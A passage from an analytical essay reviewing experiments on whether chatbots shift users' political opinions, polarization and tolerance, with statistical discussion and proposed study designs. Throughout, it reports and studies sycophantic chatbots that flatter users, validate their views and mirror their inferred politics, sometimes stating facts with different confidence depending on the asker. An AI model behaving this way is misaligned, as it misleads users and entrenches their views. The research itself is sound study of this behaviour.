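They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing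 to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

The effects were larger among people who only read a reply, and it made no difference whether they believed a human or an AI had written it. Approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be how approval discourages people from reconciling. This is a reason to suspect that sycophantic chatbots could also make people less patient with opponents.

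But the study doesn't show that talking to a chatbot is worse than talking to nobody, because it had no neutral comparison. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. According to a 2025 draft of the paper, the disapproving chatbot's instructions were to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. If that chatbot made people feel guilty and the approving one had no effect, the results would look the same. The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did, so the study estimates how people would respond if a typical chatbot of the time became highly critical.

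### Political talk with an agreeable chatbot

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested political opinions directly, with 3,285 participants in three experiments. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In the first experiment, participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, then had a short conversation with one of four chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

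- one with no special instructions
- one with instructions to validate the participant's view
- one with instructions to question it
- one that talked about owning cats and dogs

The second experiment moved to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used the newer GPT-5.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made views 2.28 points less extreme than the conversation about pets did. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly change how extreme views were, although the researchers had expected it to.

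The conversation about pets solves the problem with the *Science* study by showing that agreement and disagreement each have their own effect. But the effects are small, and the chatbot most like the one people use at home had no clear effect.

The third experiment separated the effect of facts from that of flattery. A validating chatbot made views more extreme than a questioning one did only when both supplied facts. One-sided evidence seems to have moved people more than praise did, as a partisan newspaper might. People also considered the questioning chatbot highly biased and the validating one unbiased, which makes them less likely to allow for its slant.

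### Do ordinary chatbots pull people towards the middle?

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* published *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, in which its data journalist John Burn-Murdoch concluded that chatbots moderate political views. He used simulated users and tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society to test how the main chatbots steer political conversations. According to MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*, the answers came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey.

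Every chatbot nudged the conversation away from the most extreme positions. The news site Hvylya reports that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, leaned towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek leaned towards the centre-left. A strong conservative would therefore hear more moderate views from any of them, including Grok.

The analysis is limited because it used simulated users. Unlike a program playing a voter, real people may have friends who share their views and may be annoyed when a chatbot contradicts them. They can ignore an answer, argue with it or switch to a more agreeable chatbot. The analysis is therefore evidence about what chatbots tell people, but it can't show whether this makes people's views more moderate. UnHerd (2026), an online magazine, called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science.

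*AI Pandering* (2026), another simulation, seems to contradict it. Language models played users with various political leanings, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations, and most strongly for users with extreme views. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on who seemed to be asking. Penn State similarly reports that models mirrored a user's politics more when they could infer them from the conversation.

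Both simulations could be right. Suppose political views run from 0 to 100, a chatbot's usual answers sit at 45, and it answers a user at 95 as if its own position were 65. It has pandered by moving 20 points toward the user, but it is still 30 points more moderate than they are. Whether this makes the user more moderate depends on whether they notice the disagreement or the encouragement.

In a March 2026 experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest savings. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then made their final choice either immediately or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes.

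The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it narrowed the gap between the views of people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, and its effect was not clearly different from that of having no conversation.

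Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the information in the answers. This fits the finding that people who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning. The explanation fits less well with Rathje and colleagues' finding that people thought validating chatbots were unbiased. The decisions also differ from political ones, because someone who has just read about an unfamiliar investment has little attachment to a first guess, whereas many people have held their views on abortion for decades.

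In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute asked 1,147 British adults to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. The two methods were almost equally effective at increasing belief in true statements and reducing belief in false ones. Both also made people agree somewhat more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, so a small shift to the left can happen without a chatbot.

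In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed people's beliefs more than the ordinary version did. This conflicts with the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues, which used the same model. One reason could be that the British participants were looking up facts, while the Americans were discussing an opinion. The British measure of extremism also counted only people who crossed from one side of an issue to the other, so it would not have counted someone who went from agreeing to agreeing strongly.

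### Chatbots that argue back

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel tested whether a chatbot could moderate people's views by disagreeing with them. They ran two experiments in January and February 2025 with 1,035 Americans in total. Each person rated their position on gun regulation, energy policy, the budget deficit and the war in Ukraine, then explained their view on the issue where it was most extreme. A chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini argued against that view for at least six messages. One version argued bluntly, while another acknowledged the person's points, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A comparison group talked to a chatbot about firefighters.

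Arguing with a chatbot moderated people's positions by just under 0.3 standard deviations compared with talking about firefighters, and the tone made no difference. The comparison group is essential because researchers who pick each person's most extreme answer should expect it to be a little less extreme the second time, whatever happens in between. In the first experiment alone, the differences between the groups in how far people moderated were small enough to be chance, so this result depends on combining the two experiments.

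Tone mattered much more for how people felt about their opponents. Participants who talked to the chatbot that listened felt 0.23 standard deviations warmer towards people who disagreed with them than the comparison group did, and 0.55 warmer than participants who talked to the blunt chatbot. This implies that bluntness made people colder towards their opponents. Those who talked to the chatbot that listened were also more willing than the blunt chatbot's users to talk to a person who disagreed with them. Hruschka and Appel measured all of this right after the conversation, so they can't tell how long the changes lasted.

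For *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 in September 2025. The chatbot posed as a member of the person's own party or of the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The table shows how much smaller the gap in warmth between the two parties was in each group than among people whose chatbot posed as an agreeing member of their own party. Before the conversations, the gap averaged 47.5 points.

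| The chatbot's role | Reduction in the gap in warmth |
| --- | --- |
| Own party, disagreed | 3.1 points |
| Other party, agreed | 5.3 points |
| Other party, disagreed | 3.0 points |

The reduction of 5.3 points is more than half as large as the rise that Tyler and Iyengar estimated for 2016 to 2020. But participants' positions on the issues did not change, and at least four weeks later the differences in warmth between the groups were no longer significant. Since every participant talked to a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the agreeing ally made people more hostile or left them as they were.

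In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, people with moderate views seemed more open to persuasion, while those with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when a chatbot contradicted them. The researchers inferred this from reading the conversations and describe it as exploratory. Hruschka and Appel's experiments are better evidence, and they found that a chatbot that argued against people's views moderated the ones they held most strongly.

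Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events can shift people's social and political opinions, although nobody designed the summaries to persuade.

### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement between the experiments disappears once the chatbot's instructions and the comparison group are taken into account:

| Experiment | The chatbot | Compared with | Main result |
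| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approved of the user's conduct | A disapproving chatbot | User more sure of being right, less willing to make up |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validated the user's view | Talk about pets | More extreme and more certain |
| Rathje and colleagues | No special instructions | Talk about pets | No significant change in extremity |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary level of sycophancy | No conversation | Opposite sides moved closer |
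| Luettgau and colleagues | Ordinary chatbots | Web search | Almost identical changes in belief |
| Hruschka and Appel | Argued back while listening | Talk about firefighters | Less extreme, warmer to opponents |
| Kim and colleagues | Posed as an agreeing opponent | An agreeing ally | Warmer to the other party, but not a month later |

Chatbots told to agree with users tend to harden their opinions, while those told to argue tend to soften them. Chatbots with ordinary settings had no clear effect or moved people's views slightly closer together. I think a few minutes with a typical chatbot probably doesn't make most people's political views more extreme.

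Regular use could still have different effects. In these experiments, people talked to a chatbot that had little information about them. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation can infer its user's politics, and the Penn State findings suggest that it would then mirror those politics more. People can also choose their chatbot, and Rathje and colleagues found that they preferred the agreeable one. Very little is known about effects that build up over time. Kim and colleagues found that the effects of one conversation on warmth faded, but daily conversations might renew such effects before they fade.

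### From opinions to tolerance

Almost all of these results concern agreement, certainty, warmth or knowledge rather than political tolerance. Even warmth is a poor substitute for tolerance, since it was only weakly related to views on censorship in the surveys by Holliday and colleagues.

Some of the measures come closer to tolerance. Hruschka and Appel measured willingness to talk to an opponent, which is a kind of everyday tolerance, although someone might refuse to talk to an opponent and still defend the opponent's right to speak. Kim and colleagues asked about anti-democratic attitudes, which can include support for censorship, but their main findings are about warmth and how far apart people think the parties are.

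None of the main results shows whether talking to a chatbot changes a person's willingness to let opponents speak, teach or publish. Researchers could find out by adding the least-liked-group questions to the end of a similar experiment. The questions would take each participant only a few minutes.

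## Tracing a national trend to chatbots

Even if an experiment showed that talking to a chatbot makes people less willing to let their opponents speak, that alone would not explain a national decline. The effect would have to be large enough, and reach enough people, to change national survey results, and researchers would have to separate it from the effects of everything else that changed after 2022.

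### How large the effect would have to be

If chatbots affect only their users, the effect on national tolerance is the share of adults who use them multiplied by the average effect on those users.

The General Social Survey can detect only fairly large changes. Between two recent rounds, the change in support for letting the racist speak has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If support truly fell by two standard errors, the measured fall would miss the usual threshold for significance about half the time. For the survey to detect a fall four times out of five, the fall has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6 points (7 with Davis's allowance for clustering).

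Now suppose that 15% of adults use chatbots for politics. For the national figure to fall by 6 points, the average fall among them would have to be

$$\frac{6}{0.15} = 40 \text{ points}.$$

About half of Americans would allow a racist to give a speech. If these users started at the same rate, only one in ten of them would still allow it afterwards.

The 15% is a reasonable guess, but the right figure depends on what counts as political use. Three weeks before the midterms, 8% of U.S. adults were using chatbots for election information (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of those users, 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026), which is about 3% of all adults. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered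 voters polled in May expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates.

Looser definitions give higher figures. About 20% of Americans had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, though only a third of them had been looking for it (Shin, *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, 2026). Fifteen percent get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and another 20% do so rarely (Haner, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, 2026). In another survey, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so at most 44% do (Verasight, *Views on AI in elections*, 2026). And 77% at least sometimes come across AI summaries in search results (Eddy, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 2026).

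| Who counts as affected | Share of adults | Average fall needed among them for a 6-point national fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use chatbots for election information | 8% | 75 points |
| Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% | 40 points |
| Got political information from a chatbot in the past week | 20% | 30 points |
| Ever get news from chatbots | 35% | 17 points |
| Ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 44% | 14 points |
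| Use chatbots for anything | 49% | 12 points |
| See AI summaries in search results at least sometimes | 77% | 8 points |

The effect in the first row is impossible for the racist speaker, because support can't fall by 75 points from 50%. The required effect shrinks further down the table, but the groups there include many people who rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were about elections or voting, and under 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that people mostly ask it for political information, not recommendations, and do so more often near elections.

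One experiment provides a comparison for these required effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters access to a chatbot they had built. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. After eight weeks, support for a monthly payment had moved by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly with other participants moved support by 21 points.

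If political users, 15% of the population, all moved by 21 points, the national figure would change by about 3 points, half the smallest change the General Social Survey can reliably detect. If they moved by 1 point, it would change by 0.15 points. The quiet version had so little effect partly because the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never came across the subject. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

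This is only an analogy, because Velez and colleagues tested arguments about basic income, on which few people have firm views, rather than flattery or tolerance. Flattery might reduce tolerance without any talk of politics, if people become less patient in general when they are told they are right in their quarrels. The relevant share would then be the 49% who use chatbots for anything, and the required fall among them would be 12 points.

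Looking only at young people doesn't help much. Among adults under 30, 27% had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, against 11% of those aged 65 and over. But adults under 30 would give only about 230 of the answers in each round of the General Social Survey, so the smallest fall in tolerance that researchers could reliably detect among them is about 13 points. To produce a fall that large, tolerance would have to drop 48 points among the young people who use chatbots this way.

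If, more plausibly, 15% of adults became 5 points less tolerant, the national figure would fall by 0.75 points. Detecting that drop would take about 70,000 answers in each round, compared with about 1,100 now. FIRE's student polls are nearly large enough, so sampling error isn't the main obstacle there.

### Before and after the release

To measure an effect by comparing the years before and after ChatGPT's release, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. The General Social Survey has too few readings for that. In 2024, for example, 63.3% of respondents would have let an atheist teach, and the apparent effect of chatbots on that figure depends entirely on the assumption about the missing world:

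| Assumption about tolerance without chatbots | Expected in 2024 | Apparent effect of chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rise from 2006 to 2018 would have continued | 69.1% | −5.8 points |
| It would have stayed at its 2022 level | 66.9% | −3.6 points |
| The fall from 2021 to 2022 would have continued at the same pace | 63.3% | None |

(The last row treats the 2021 and 2022 interviews as 18 months apart, the distance between the middles of the two rounds.)

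Other events also happened between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, including the start of the war in Gaza and a presidential campaign. More frequent surveys can separate the effects of sudden events, since a jump in the week after an attack is probably related to the attack. But Americans took up chatbots gradually, so any effect they had would probably look like a slow drift, as would the effects of many other causes.

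### Comparing users with non-users

A survey could compare the tolerance of people who use chatbots with that of people who don't. A difference would not by itself show that chatbots caused it, because people choose whether to use them and the two groups differed before chatbots existed.

Age alone could produce a gap in tolerance between chatbot users and non-users. Suppose that 55% of users and 25% of non-users are under 40, and that both age groups still give the answers they gave in 2018. Users would then score about 1.5 points lower than non-users on tolerance of the racist, and about 1.8 points higher on tolerance of the militarist. An analyst who ignored age could wrongly conclude that chatbots make people less supportive of racists' rights and more supportive of militarists' rights.

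Researchers can adjust for age, education and race. Shin found that 19% of Democrats, 20% of independents and 22% of Republicans had recently got political information from a chatbot, so party matters less. Temperament is much harder to adjust for. Someone who hates being contradicted may prefer a chatbot to an argumentative friend, and would probably have been less tolerant anyway.

Comparing users with non-users can also hide a real effect, because non-users read AI-written text in search summaries, online comments and perhaps the news. Suppose that half of adults use chatbots, that chatbots lower tolerance by 4 points among them, and that AI-written text lowers it by 3 points among everyone else. Tolerance would fall by 3.5 points nationally, but the gap between users and non-users would be only 1 point. The Facebook trials had the same limitation.

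### Age, period and cohort

Some claims about chatbots are really claims about Generation Z, the first generation to use them as young adults. If its members are less tolerant than older people, the reason could be their age (an age effect), something happening now (a period effect), or when they were born (a cohort effect). Surveys can't fully separate the three, even with large samples.

Write a person's expected tolerance as

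$$T = m + \alpha A + \pi P + \gamma C,$$

where $A$ is age, $P$ is the year of the survey, $C$ is the year of birth, and $\alpha$, $\pi$ and $\gamma$ are the changes in tolerance per year of each. Now take any number $k$, add it to the age and cohort slopes, and subtract it from the period slope:

$$(\alpha + k)A + (\pi - k)P + (\gamma + k)C = \alpha A + \pi P + \gamma C + k(A - P + C).$$

Age equals survey year minus birth year, so $A - P + C = 0$ and the last term disappears. The two sets of slopes predict the same answer for every person in every survey, so no data can distinguish between them.

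For example, suppose that everyone becomes half a point less tolerant each year, regardless of age or birth year. Setting $k = -0.5$ gives a second story in which the calendar year has no effect, but people lose half a point with each year of age, and people born in each year are half a point less tolerant than those born the year before were at the same age. In both stories, 20-year-olds in 2026 are 5 points less tolerant than 20-year-olds were in 2016, and 30-year-olds in 2026 are 5 points less tolerant than the same people were at 20. Chatbots could explain the first story but probably not the second.

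Researchers can separate the effects of age, generation and changing times only by making an assumption. Chong and colleagues assumed that ageing has no effect, and concluded that tolerance of racists changed between generations but not much from survey to survey. If people become 0.3 points more tolerant of racists with each year of age, the same data imply that changing times lowered everyone's tolerance by 0.3 points a year, or about 13 points between 1976 and 2018.

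Adding $k$ changes the slope of a trend but not its bends, so conclusions drawn from bends are safer. Tolerance of racists slipped only slightly among the boomers, then dropped sharply from Generation X onwards. That finding doesn't depend on the assumption about ageing. A sudden fall among people of all ages after 2022 would also be recognisable as a period effect. But an effect confined to young people, on whom chatbots should have the most influence, would look much like a change between generations.

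FIRE polls students, who are about the same age every year, so a change from one year to the next measures $\pi + \gamma$, the period and cohort effects together. A rise in acceptance of shouting down speakers could come from events in those years or from the arrival of students born later. A panel follows the same people as they age, so it measures $\alpha + \pi$, the age and period effects together. Ageing probably changes tolerance very little over three or four years, so a panel of that length comes much closer to isolating the period effect.

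### The Reddit study

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT's release date directly, with political comments in place of survey answers. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 users on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before the release with the three months after it, and did the same for the dates exactly one year earlier. Subtracting the earlier winter's change from the change around the release should remove effects that recur every year, such as seasonal shifts in mood.

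They scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by matching its words to those each party used in Congress in 2021. Republicans, for instance, prefer "death tax" to "estate tax". They then sorted commenters into liberal-leaning, neutral and conservative-leaning groups by the average slant of their comments between June 1 and December 1, 2021.

On this measure, the release of ChatGPT moved liberal-leaning authors 0.0030 further left and conservative-leaning authors 0.0026 further right. Most comments score close to zero, so Wang and colleagues equate even this small shift to moving a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. The shift appeared in the first weeks after the release, with little trend beforehand. Wang and colleagues also repeated the analysis with false release dates a year, six months and three weeks earlier, partly to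 rule out the midterm elections of November 8, 2022, as the cause. They found no polarization at any of these dates.

The proposed explanation for the shift is sycophancy. Comments that a detector classed as AI-written tended to agree with the post they answered, whichever side it took. Since people often reply to posts they agree with, this would make both camps more extreme.

Adding up the study's own estimates raises a serious doubt. The table shows each group's average slant relative to autumn 2021, with positive numbers meaning more conservative.

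| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023, after ChatGPT's release | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

Neither group moved much when ChatGPT came out. The estimated effect comes almost entirely from the previous winter, when both groups drifted towards the centre. The method assumes that drift is normal for the season, so it counts the lack of drift a year later as polarization.

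The drift could easily be an artefact of how the researchers sorted people. A commenter who happened to quote a Democratic senator in October 2021 might be classed as liberal-leaning, then sound less liberal in December without having changed their mind. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It would affect the earlier winter, because its "before" months fall inside the sorting period, but not the ChatGPT winter, which falls entirely outside it. It would also be strongest among people who had written few comments, since their politics are harder to estimate. The estimated effect was indeed about four times as large among less active commenters.

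Wang and colleagues explain that last result by arguing that less active authors used ChatGPT more. Their evidence is that these authors' comments became longer and more machine-like relative to the earlier winter. But this evidence has the same weakness, since in the ChatGPT winter itself the comments stayed about the same length and the detector rated them slightly more likely to be human.

The finding on hostility is stronger. Hostility in comments fell in all the groups after ChatGPT's release, mostly that winter. Toxicity, a separate score, fell less clearly. However, the months before the release included the midterm campaign, while the autumn of 2021 had no national election, so hostility might have fallen after November 8 even without ChatGPT.

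Even a sound result would not measure tolerance among the public, because the study covers only people who comment about politics on one website. There is also reason to doubt that the word-matching method captures people's politics at all, since it classes the writers of half the comments as conservative-leaning on a forum with a reputation for leaning left. A comment's tone also doesn't show its writer's views on other people's rights. A courteous argument for banning a speaker, written with a chatbot's help, would score as civil. The study ends in early 2023, when few Americans had tried ChatGPT.

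### Designs that could settle the matter

The most useful thing researchers could do quickly is re-interview a panel that began before chatbots. Mutz's is nearly ideal, because a national sample answered questions about their least-liked groups four times, the last a month before the release. Repeating those questions with the same people and asking how much they use chatbots would show whether tolerance fell more among heavy users than among others. The four earlier rounds would show whether tolerance in the two groups was already diverging.

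Such a panel could detect much smaller effects than the General Social Survey can. Suppose 1,500 members answer again, half of them use chatbots, tolerance scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, and old and new scores correlate at 0.6. The panel would then reliably detect a difference of about 4 points between users and non-users, compared with an effect of 40 for the General Social Survey. It would still miss any influence that reaches both groups equally, and people who took up chatbots after 2022 may have changed for other reasons.

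Researchers could also study what happens when a government blocks a chatbot. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI cut off Italian users for about four weeks. Comparing Italians with people in neighbouring countries before, during and after the suspension would in principle avoid the problem that people choose whether to use chatbots, but the suspension was probably too short and too early for this to work. If 14% of Italians used ChatGPT, as in the United States at the time, a 6-point national change would have required a 43-point change among users within a month. A longer interruption would be a better test, as would a university that gave accounts to some departments a year before others.

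Randomly blocking access for individuals is more practical. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users $40 a week to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations, and spent time with more people in person.

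More time with people could raise or lower users' tolerance, depending on whether those people agree with them. A trial of this size would reliably detect an effect of 5 or 6 points per user if participants answered the least-liked-group questions before and after it. But two weeks without a chatbot may not undo the effects of several years of use, just as switching off X's algorithm did not undo its effect.

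Long trials that change the chatbot's behaviour are also feasible. Velez and colleagues kept people on their platform for about twelve weeks, and 81% of them answered the final survey. Researchers could use the same platform to give people a chatbot that agrees with them, one that politely disagrees, or an ordinary one, then ask everyone whether the group they like least should be allowed to speak and teach. They would also need a fourth group with no chatbot, since the original trial gave everyone a chatbot and so couldn't measure the effect of having one. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) also includes a longitudinal experiment, in which about 1,280 people talked either to a chatbot standing in for the other political side or to one about cats and dogs. None of these trials was designed to measure tolerance.

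Randomised trials would still miss effects on the whole country, which only a comparison between countries could detect. A third round of the Future of Free Speech survey that included questions about chatbot use would show whether tolerance fell further in countries where more people use chatbots.
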